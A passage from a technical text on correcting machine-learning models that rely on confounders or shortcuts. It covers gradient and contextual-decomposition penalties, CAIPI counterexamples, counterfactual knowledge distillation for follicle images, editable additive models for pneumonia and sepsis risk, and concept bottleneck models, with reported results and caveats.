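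After retraining, the hyperspectral network's accuracy on the original images fell from 99 to 95 per cent, as one would expect if the agar had been helping. The researchers had no images without the confounder, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform fill. With the average colour of the background as the fill, accuracy rose from 81 per cent before the correction to 87 per cent after it. With the average colour of the whole image, it rose from 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 82 per cent. The corrected network relied on the leaf spots that the original had mostly ignored, and could still classify samples without visible symptoms.

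The correction didn't fully work on the network given only three colour channels. Its accuracy fell from 89 to 87 per cent, and it still used the background in some cases, even though the researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000. They think this is because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the three colour channels don't include. Penalising the wrong features only helps if the data also contain the right ones.

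Schramowski and colleagues also returned to the horses with copyright tags, using five of the 20 categories in the PASCAL VOC benchmark. After they trained the model with masks over the tags, its attribution maps no longer highlighted them, and test accuracy fell from 78 to 73 per cent. Using the tags would have helped a model on the test pictures, so the fall doesn't show whether the corrected model was better or worse at recognising horses.

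An online study with 106 participants tested whether people care if a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons. Everyone watched a simulated model improve until it made no mistakes. Participants who saw no explanations, or saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, became more confident that the model had learned the rule. Those who saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule did not.

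### Coloured patches on skin lesions

A gradient penalty is expensive to train with, because the computer has to calculate gradients of gradients. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, a method that splits the network's output score $g(x)$ layer by layer into two parts,

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the contribution of a chosen group of features and $\gamma(x)$ is everything else. The loss then penalises the distance between $\beta(x)$ and a target set by the expert, which is zero if the features are irrelevant. The computer can calculate the split in the same pass that produces the prediction, so training needs less memory. And because the method scores groups of features, an expert can object to a combination.

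Rieger and colleagues tried this on a collection of skin-lesion photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), with 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant cases. About half of the benign images showed a coloured patch, like a sticking plaster, and none of the malignant ones did. A program made the masks by dividing each image into segments and marking those whose colour was far from typical Caucasian skin. This rule would need changing for darker skin.

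The researchers measured performance on test images without patches by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. The uncorrected network scored 0.87, and the network trained with the contextual decomposition penalty scored 0.89. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered the score to 0.75. This wasn't an entirely fair trial of that penalty, because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and kept them from trying many settings.

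A network trained after discarding every image with a patch scored 0.88. So anyone who knew about the patches and was willing to lose that many benign images could have got about half of the small improvement without an explanation method. The plant biologists couldn't discard images this way, because every leaf disc was on agar.

The contextual decomposition penalty has a clearer advantage when the confounder isn't confined to one part of the image. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test images. A mask can't separate colour from shape, since both occupy the same pixels, so they instead penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. This raised test accuracy from 0.2 to 31 per cent, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent, but the network still misclassified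 more than two-thirds of the digits.

### Six methods compared

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six correction methods on the same data. Four penalise wrong reasons, each using a different kind of explanation. One rewards attention to the right region, and one, CAIPI, adds altered copies of the training images.

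On digits with a decoy square, the uncorrected model scored 78.9 per cent and every method raised this to between 96 and 99 per cent, close to the 98.8 per cent of a model trained without decoys. The methods differed more on pictures of clothing with the same kind of decoy, where the uncorrected model scored 58.3 per cent. The gradient penalty raised this to 89.4 per cent and the contextual decomposition penalty to only 76.7, while the method that rewards the right region made no difference. Rewarding attention to the clothes evidently didn't stop the model from also using the square. With the gradient penalty, a few dozen masks were enough to overcome the decoy.

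None of the six methods improved accuracy on the ISIC skin lesion images, where the confounder was a real coloured patch. But accuracy may be the wrong measure if the test images contain patches too, so Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of each explanation fell on the confounder. Every method reduced that amount.

Their results give some reason to distrust that measure as well. On the digits, the gradient penalty cut the share falling on the decoy from 23.1 per cent to zero when the researchers measured it with input gradients, which the penalty targets. When they measured it with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the image, the share fell only from 59.8 to 32.1 per cent. Both figures describe the same networks, so at least one kind of explanation must be misleading. This matters for the sugar beet study because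 Schramowski and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by inspecting the same kind of map that the penalty was optimising. Their test with replaced backgrounds is better evidence than those maps.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried arbitrary masks, which would not be expected to help. With these, the contextual decomposition penalty improved accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 for correct masks, so little of that gain can be credited to the expert's knowledge. The gradient penalty depended much more on the masks being correct, with a gain of 3.3 points from arbitrary masks and 19.9 from correct ones.

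### Flat at the training points, steep in between

The gradient penalty is less reliable for neural networks than for the linear model in the example. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so a slope of zero at the training examples means that the feature has no influence. A neural network can have a slope of zero at every training example, but the feature can still affect its output between them.

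In the two-feature problem, a rule can avoid the penalty entirely even though the confounder decides nearly every answer. The rule $s = x_1 + 4\,\mathrm{sign}(x_2)$ has zero gradient with respect to the confounder everywhere except at the jump at $x_2 = 0$, so its penalty is zero. It is right 97.7 per cent of the time while the link holds and 50.1 per cent once the link is broken. A network can't jump quite so abruptly, but it can come close if its weights are large enough.

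*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and proves a version of it for Gaussian processes, a family of models whose smoothness can be set directly. If the only constraint is a zero gradient at the training points, the output still changes with the irrelevant feature, and the change is small only if the model is very smooth. The loss of Ross and colleagues relies on weight decay to keep the model smooth. But weight decay doesn't distinguish between the confounder and the valid feature, so it also stops the model from responding sharply to things it should respond to.

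Heo and colleagues propose changing the masked features during training and requiring the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction error, $m_n$ is the expert's mask, and $\epsilon$ is a change of at most $\kappa$ to each masked feature. The maximum picks out the most damaging change. In the two-feature problem, a change of up to 2 would usually carry $x_2$ across zero and expose the jump, but a change of up to 0.1 would usually miss it. Developers therefore still have to choose $\kappa$. Similarly, Ross and colleagues had avoided perturbations because somebody has to decide what counts as a sensible change to a feature.

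Perturbation works less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that each equal the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. For $K = 10$, this weight is 1/2 with 10 irrelevant features and 1/100 with 990. The added noise averages out across many irrelevant features, so the model can predict the label from their mean. This is a serious problem for images in which half of the pixels are irrelevant.

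They therefore combined perturbation with the gradient penalty. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst, such as benign lesions without a patch. The digit task is a harder version of the decoy test, in which the decoy fills half of the image.

| Training method | Digits with decoy | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
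| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Most damaging perturbation | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Perturbation and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The plant leaf images come from Schramowski and colleagues, again with the background replaced for testing. The contextual decomposition penalty did far worse than in the study that introduced it. Heo and colleagues point out that they used a different network and a different version of the decoy test, so the penalty's success seems to depend on the setup.

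On the skin lesions, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 per cent, but lowered it on cancers from 79.6 to 63.2 per cent. The model therefore missed more than a third of the cancers instead of a fifth. Neither group has patches, so the average of the two accuracies is a fair measure of how well a model classifies lesions without patches. That average is about 68 per cent for the uncorrected model, 65 with the gradient penalty, 67 with the contextual decomposition penalty and 70 with perturbation and the gradient penalty combined. The main effect of either penalty on its own was to make the model more likely to classify a lesion as benign.

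On these results, the combined method replaces the plain gradient penalty as the one to try first. The evidence isn't overwhelming, because the study used small networks on three of its four datasets. On the fourth, which contained photographs of six kinds of object, it used a larger pretrained network. There the gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4 to 88.3 per cent, while the combined method lowered it only to 94.6 and did more to reduce the network's reliance on irrelevant regions.

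### When a constraint saves labels

An expert's knowledge might also let developers make do with fewer labelled examples. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, analyse when this happens. They treat the expert's statement as a limit on the set of models that training may choose from. Let $\mathcal{H}_\tau$ be the models that violate the statement by at most $\tau$ on average. If $h$ is the model in this set that makes the fewest errors on $n$ labelled examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out a correction for having checked the constraint on only some inputs,

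$$\mathrm{err}(h) \le \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}_\tau} \mathrm{err}(h') + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_\tau) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $R_n$ measures how well the models in the set can fit random labels. A constraint makes the set smaller, which lowers $R_n$, but it may also exclude the best model, which raises the minimum. As $n$ grows, $R_n$ shrinks even without the constraint, so the constraint helps less, but any increase in the minimum remains.

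For linear models with many features and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, $R_n$ is at most $B/\sqrt n$, where $B$ limits the size of the weights. If the expert can specify the direction of the gradient to within an angle $\tau$, this bound is multiplied by about $\sin\tau$. An angle of 6 degrees cuts it to roughly a tenth, which would otherwise take a hundred times as many labels. No radiologist could specify a gradient that precisely, and a mask gives much less information. In the same setting, a mask that leaves $k$ of $d$ features multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{k/d}$, so ruling out three-quarters of the features lowers the bound as much as having four times as many labels.

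The reduction in training examples can be larger in practice. On their tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples when they masked everything except the four corner pixels that mattered for one of the rules. Without a mask, they needed almost 10,000 examples to reach the same accuracy.

This theory assumes that the model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. It therefore leaves out the main reason for masking a confounder, which is that the confounder's link to the label may not hold in use. That reason comes from the expert rather than the data. In the two-feature problem, forcing the confounder's weight to zero raises the lowest achievable error on the collected data from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent, and with plenty of labels the theorem gives no reason to do that.

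Pukdee and colleagues also found a better way to enforce a constraint than adding a penalty to the loss. Their procedure repeatedly finds the model that satisfies the constraint and is closest to the current one, then trains the current model on the labels and on the constrained model's predictions for unlabelled examples. In a synthetic test with two-layer networks, this was clearly the most accurate method when labels were scarce. Networks trained with a plain penalty didn't satisfy the constraint as well on new inputs, which fits the argument that such penalties act only locally.

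### Features that nobody masked

A penalty discourages only the features in the mask. Rieger and colleagues encountered this limit with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among people who did not reoffend, an ordinary network wrongly flagged 47 per cent of the Black defendants and 22 per cent of the white ones. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44 and 23 per cent, because other attributes, such as age, differ between the groups. Rieger and colleagues got a better result, 39 and 20 per cent, by making the network give more importance to race, which an expert might first have thought to rule out. The aim was to let the network learn how the other attributes depended on race.

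Suppressing one shortcut can also strengthen another. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for models with several shortcuts, cites earlier work in which this happened. Similarly, after Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches in the skin lesion images, attribution maps showed that the model was responding to the dark corners of some images, a confounder they hadn't known about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that many correction methods require developers to know the shortcut in advance. The dark corners were found only because someone inspected the maps again after the first correction.

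## Teaching a model with counterexamples

A gradient penalty only works on models whose gradients a computer can calculate, and developers have to choose its strength. They can instead keep the loss unchanged and add training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the horse benchmark had contained enough tagged pictures of cars, the tag would have done little to help the Fisher vector model identify horses. Developers can use the expert's objection to work out which examples are missing.

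### Copies with the irrelevant part changed

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure called CAIPI. The name is short for caipirinha, a drink made with limes, because the procedure uses LIME to explain predictions. CAIPI extends active learning, in which an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples that would be most informative and a person labels them. Each round has five steps:

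1. The algorithm picks an unlabelled example.
2. The model predicts its label, and LIME shows which components, such as words in a document or regions of an image, contributed most.
3. The user checks both. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label and can ignore the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation isn't, the user marks the components that should not have counted.
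4. For each marked component, a program makes $c$ copies of the example, changing that component and keeping the label.
5. The model trains again on the enlarged dataset.

The program can fill the marked component with a random value, an alternative value, or the value from another training example of the same class. The last option would do little against a confounder that looks the same throughout a class, since replacing the tag in one horse picture with the tag from another still leaves a tag in the picture.

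The two-feature problem from the discussion of penalties shows how many copies are needed. Suppose the expert rules out the confounder $x_2$, and the program makes $c$ copies of every example in which $x_2$ has a random sign. Fitting a linear rule by least squares then gives the confounder a weight, relative to the valid feature, of

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{r}{1.25 - r^2}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

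Without copies, the weight is 4, as before. Adding one copy per example lowers the weight to 0.5, which raises accuracy where the link is broken from 53.9 to 80.7 per cent. Adding five copies per example lowers the weight to 0.14 and raises accuracy to 83.9 per cent, compared with 84.1 per cent for a weight of zero.

Teso and Kersting saw a similar pattern on a dataset of 70,000 pictures of clothing with a decoy patch in one corner. A simple neural network scored 48.2 per cent on test images in which the patch was random. Adding one counterexample copy of each training image raised this to 82.1 per cent, three copies raised it to 85.1 per cent, and five to 85.8 per cent. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 85.3 per cent.

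The model also affects whether copies help. Teso and Kersting used the tiny coloured images, in which either of two rules gives the right answer, and tried to steer two linear classifiers towards one rule or the other. The corrections had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which kept using both rules, but clearly worked on a version biased towards rules with few features. In a third test, on posts from an atheist and a Christian newsgroup, corrections made the explanations agree better with a list of relevant words. An automatic procedure had compiled that list, so the result is only weak evidence of what a person would have marked.

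In all of these tests, a program made the corrections instead of a person, and they were always right and complete. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight in training when a real user's corrections might be unreliable.

In a separate study of trust, 17 undergraduates watched a simulated model learn to classify black-and-white images of nine pixels. They saw three sessions with identical predictions, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. After the first session, which had no explanations, 6 of the 17 believed that the model had learned the correct rule. Eleven believed it after the session in which the explanations came to match the correct rule, and 2 after the session in which they didn't. Each student saw all three sessions, so the answers may partly reflect the contrast between them.

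CAIPI depends on the quality of the explanations. LIME samples randomly and can explain the same prediction differently each time, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the components it picked most often. In a longer version of the paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) warn that explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and may draw the user's attention to the wrong things. They recommend leaving explanations out of the first few rounds.

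A user can tell CAIPI only what to ignore. Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid, in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, call such feedback "destructive" and propose a method that lets experts contribute knowledge as well. CAIPI also needs a part of the input that the user can point to and a program can overwrite, so it can correct a model's reliance on a copyright tag but not on the size of an object.

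### A shortcut based on size

In one toxicology task, the problem was size. To test whether a chemical harms reproduction, laboratories count the follicles in the ovaries of rats whose mothers were exposed to it. They count primordial follicles, which have a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, separately from growing follicles, which have more than one. The work is tedious and requires highly trained staff.

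Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, examined a model that accurately distinguished primordial from growing follicles in test images. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation didn't match the biologists' strategy, but nobody could tell from them what the model was doing instead. The researchers then trained a second classifier on images with everything outside the follicle blacked out, and generated counterfactuals for it. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the generator made it larger without adding cells. Strictly speaking, this showed the second classifier's strategy, not the original model's.

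Growing follicles do tend to be larger, so size is a good clue most of the time. The dataset that Bender and colleagues released in October 2025 has 1,507 images:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Primordial** | 776 | 155 |
| **Growing** | 117 | 459 |

A rule that used only size would classify 82 per cent of these images correctly, but it would misclassify every large primordial follicle and every small growing one.

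### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender and colleagues correct such models with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses counterfactuals both to reveal the fault and as training data to repair it. Each round works as follows:

1. For each training image, a generator produces a realistic counterfactual that the model assigns to the other class.
2. A teacher, who may be a person or a program, compares it with the original and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
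3. If it hasn't, the counterfactual joins the training data with the original image's label.
4. The model trains again on the enlarged dataset.
5. The generator makes counterfactuals for validation images, and the teacher judges those too.

Suppose the generator enlarges a small primordial follicle so that the model classifies it as "growing". The teacher sees that it still has only one layer of granulosa cells and rejects the counterfactual. The enlarged follicle then goes into the training data labelled "primordial". This adds a new example of a kind that is rare in the dataset. Methods that reweight the data can only give more importance to the 155 real large primordial follicles.

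The 2025 paper is inconsistent about the third step. In its main text, as in the 2023 version, accepted counterfactuals are also added to the training data, with their new label. Its Algorithm 1 and its rule for automated teachers add only the rejected ones. The difference may not matter much, because the model already gives an accepted counterfactual the label the teacher would give it.

After the last round, developers keep the version of the model whose validation counterfactuals the teacher accepted most often. Bender and colleagues call the share of accepted counterfactuals the feedback accuracy and use it instead of ordinary validation accuracy. One task in the 2023 study was to tell muscle from cancer-associated tissue, with stain strength as the confounder. Feedback accuracy peaked in the same round as accuracy on test images without the confounding, while validation accuracy peaked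 in a different round. But feedback accuracy measures agreement with the teacher, so a model that shared the teacher's mistakes would also score well.

### Results on five tasks

Bender and colleagues divided each task's images into four groups, by class and by the confounder, and averaged the four groups' accuracies. A model that relied entirely on the confounder would score 50 per cent. The table compares CFKD with the best of five other methods on each task.

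| Task | Confounder | No correction | Best rival | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The second and third tasks use celebrity portraits, and Camelyon17 contains microscope images from several hospitals. For every task except the follicles, the researchers set the correlation strength at 0.96 and allowed 1,000 images for the correction. RR-ClArC, which penalises a trained network's sensitivity to the confounder, was the best competing method on Camelyon17 and on the follicles.

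Bender and colleagues point out that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the rival methods received perfect labels showing which group each image belonged to, which developers seldom have. But CFKD also had an advantage, because in most of the experiments its teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. The 2023 paper concedes that anyone with such data should simply train the model on it. CFKD also improved models when there was no correlation to remove, which Bender and colleagues attribute to the teacher's knowledge of other confounders. Some of the gains in the table may therefore come from the oracle's better training data.

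CFKD is most useful when the confounder and the label always go together. Reweighting can't help then, because there are no exceptions to give more weight to, but a generator can still create some. The gains were smaller with UNI, a large pretrained pathology model. On Camelyon17, CFKD raised the average group accuracy from 67.9 to 70.6 per cent when all of UNI was retrained for the task, and from 70.6 to 75.2 per cent when only a final linear layer was retrained.

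Delzer and Bender later compared CFKD with four other methods on small datasets with strong confounding, and found it the most consistently effective. Both had worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

### What the expert has to do

CFKD requires less of an expert than methods that start from a mask or a list of confounders. A pathologist who can tell the two kinds of follicle apart can answer the teacher's question without suspecting that size is the problem or knowing any data science. In CAIPI, by contrast, the user has to recognise the irrelevant component in an explanation.

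For the celebrity portraits, the 2023 study generated 500 counterfactuals per round for up to five rounds, or twelve when the confounding was strongest, which would mean up to 6,000 judgements. A pathologist would need much longer to make these than an oracle, which can do it in minutes. To save time, the researchers also used a version of SpRAy's clustering to let a person judge groups of similar counterfactuals at once.

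The 2025 paper tested a human teacher only on the synthetic squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. One round with the human teacher improved the model, although the oracle did better. A third teacher, which checked whether the changes fell inside a mask of the relevant area, also helped. A teacher that accepted and rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the model's performance to chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's knowledge and not merely from having more images.

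The 2023 study had included slightly more testing with people. A human teacher gave results similar to the oracle's on portraits with artificially altered brightness. The researchers themselves judged 100 follicle counterfactuals in each of three rounds. Afterwards, the generator turned growing follicles into primordial ones by removing granulosa cells instead of shrinking them. The researchers had no unconfounded follicle images, so they reported no accuracy figures for this test. The 83.9 per cent in the later paper appears to come from an automated teacher, so neither study shows how much a biologist's feedback would improve the follicle model.

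### Dependence on the image generator

The teacher can only judge the images that the generator produces. Bender and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with different generators, and whether CFKD worked at all often depended on which generator they used.

| Task | No correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
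| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

The main results use the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) as the generator. SCE was the only generator that improved the model on Camelyon17, and two of the others made it worse.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, had designed SCE to avoid two common failures. A generator may fail to change the model's answer, as ACE did on about 97 per cent of the squares, or it may change the answer by exploiting a quirk of the model, with an edit that means nothing to a person. On Camelyon17, only 29 per cent of ACE's successful counterfactuals also changed the answer of a second network trained to imitate the first. A teacher would rightly reject the rest, but adding them to the training data would teach the model little about hospitals.

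SCE trains a copy of the model to respond more smoothly to changes in the image, and uses the copy to guide its search. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, keeps the results realistic. On the squares, CFKD with the full version of SCE removed 93 per cent of the model's errors, compared with 33 per cent without the diffusion model. Without the smoothing it removed none, because SCE changed the model's answer in only 2 per cent of attempts.

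A generator may also change several features together, as in the melanoma audit. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that fast generators often do this, for example changing a person's apparent sex along with their hair colour, while generators that follow the model's gradients are slow. It proposes changing one component of the image's internal representation at a time. Mixed changes are a particular problem for CFKD because the teacher can only accept or reject a counterexample. If a generator enlarges a follicle and also adds a layer of granulosa cells, a biologist has to accept the result, and the model's reliance on size goes uncorrected.

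## Editing what a trained model has learned

Penalties and counterexamples work indirectly, because training still determines how the parameters respond to them. If an expert can find the faulty part of a trained model, developers can change that part and leave the rest unchanged. This works well only if the part does what its name suggests and nothing else.

### Asthma and the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system, which learned rules that people could read, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

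This was true of the records. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than the average patient. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. The records therefore gave the risk averaged over the treatments $t$ that patients received:

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma}) = \sum_t P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma}, t)\,P(t\mid\text{asthma}).$$

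Suppose that 25 per cent of asthmatic patients would die if sent home and 5 per cent would die in intensive care, and that 95 per cent of them go to intensive care. The recorded death rate would be 6 per cent, below the 10.9 per cent for all patients in the project's data. But a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to know the 25 per cent risk of death if they are sent home.

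Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Unlike the link between horses and copyright tags, this correlation would also hold at any other hospital that treated asthma as an emergency. It would stop holding once hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit. The model needs no repair for other purposes. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under the usual care.

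The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to correct what the networks had presumably learned about asthma, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them correct it by changing the asthma weight by hand.

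### Curves that a person can redraw

A generalised additive model is more flexible than logistic regression and can still be read one feature at a time. It has the form

$$g(\mathrm{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_p(x_p),$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the prediction. For the risk of death, $g$ converts the probability into log odds, so the model adds up the heights of the curves and turns the total back into a probability. Caruana and colleagues added ten terms for pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps. On 14,199 pneumonia patients from the original project, the resulting model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees.

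This model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, or change it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't change the average risk score.

The curves also showed that chest pain and chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing those terms. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggests that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rule about it.

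Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, and that some curves would change if developers added or removed a feature and retrained the model. Deleting asthma from the data could therefore shift part of its effect to related features, such as wheezing. Editing the asthma curve after training avoids this shift, but it doesn't remove any part of the effect that other curves already include.

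Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer that lets clinicians make such edits without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, delete it or make it rise steadily. For the last of these, the tool finds the rising curve closest to the original. If the curve has height $s_b$ for the $n_b$ patients in bin $b$, the new heights $s'_b$ solve

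$$\min_{s'} \sum_b n_b\,(s'_b - s_b)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s'_1 \le s'_2 \le \cdots$$

The tool then shows how the edit changes accuracy, both overall and for the patients it affects, and which other characteristics those patients share.

A physician on the team used it to edit a model, trained on data from 26,564 patients, that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team thought this might reflect doctors waiting to see whether fever-lowering drugs worked, which would be the asthma problem again, and the physician flattened the dip. For breathing rates above normal, the physician adjusted the curve so that it never fell, rather than replacing it with a straight line. A line would have erased a plateau at rates common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who mostly don't need sepsis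 treatment.

Other edits rested on caution more than on medical knowledge. The sepsis model gave a lower risk to children with extremely low blood pressure, and the physician raised it. Most of those readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. In prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, Wang and colleagues would put more weight on avoiding them. The pneumonia model gave patients over 100 a much lower risk than people in their nineties. This could have been an artefact of having so few patients that old, or people who live that long might be hardier. The team had no good evidence that they were, so it set their risk equal to that of slightly younger patients. The edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but it changed two correct predictions to wrong ones among the 28 patients it affected, who were disproportionately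 women.

People also disagreed about what to edit. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model of loan repayment in which applicants with almost no debt scored worse than those with a little. Five of them found this plausible, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because other features should account for experience and the other because applicants shouldn't score lower for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable changing it without asking a finance expert.

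The accuracy figures can't show whether such edits are improvements, because the test patients received the same treatment as the training patients. Wang and colleagues recognised that they would need to monitor the edited model in use, and planned to do so for the sepsis model in a large hospital.

### Models that predict concepts first

An additive model needs inputs that mean something individually, such as age or temperature. A single pixel of an X-ray doesn't. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to convert the image into named concepts and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone:

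$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

For a knee X-ray, $\hat c$ contains estimates of joint space narrowing, bone spurs and similar signs, and $\hat y$ is the severity of osteoarthritis as radiologists grade it. If the model mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that entry in $\hat c$ and let $f$ recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention.

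They compared three ways to train the two parts. An *independent* model learns $f$ from the true concept values. A *sequential* model learns $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts. A *joint* model learns both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. They used 36,369 knee X-ray observations with ten concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. In a further test, they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds that matched the species in training but not in testing.

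| Model | Error in knee grade (scale 0–3) | Wrong bird species | Wrong species after backgrounds change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The concept models were slightly more accurate than the standard network on knee X-rays and less accurate on ordinary bird photographs. They were more accurate than the standard network when the backgrounds of the bird photographs changed, because many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training. But they still misidentified almost half of the birds in this test. Koh and colleagues don't expect the advantage to hold for every set of concepts or every change in the data.

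Correcting two concepts on the knee X-rays reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, though it took several to make a large difference. In these tests a program, not an expert, replaced the model's concept values with the recorded ones. For the knees, most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say it would take studies with people to show this. The bird results are a more optimistic estimate of what a person's corrections could achieve. Non-expert crowd workers had labelled the birds, and the researchers reduced the noise by giving every bird of a species the attributes that most workers had reported for that species. A correction therefore described the typical bird of the right species, which gave the model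 more information than someone looking at the photograph could.

Interventions can also make a model less accurate. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model for knees with $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave the concepts very little weight in training, replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when $f$ was linear, even though such models were about as accurate beforehand, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Good accuracy on both concepts and answers therefore doesn't guarantee that an expert's corrections will improve a model much.

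An intervention changes only one prediction. If the model mistakes the same artefact for a bone spur in the next X-ray, the radiologist has to correct it again. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) contrasts this with editing the model itself, for example by changing the weight it gives to a concept it shouldn't be using. Such an edit affects every later prediction, as redrawing the asthma curve does.

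### Concept scores that carry something else

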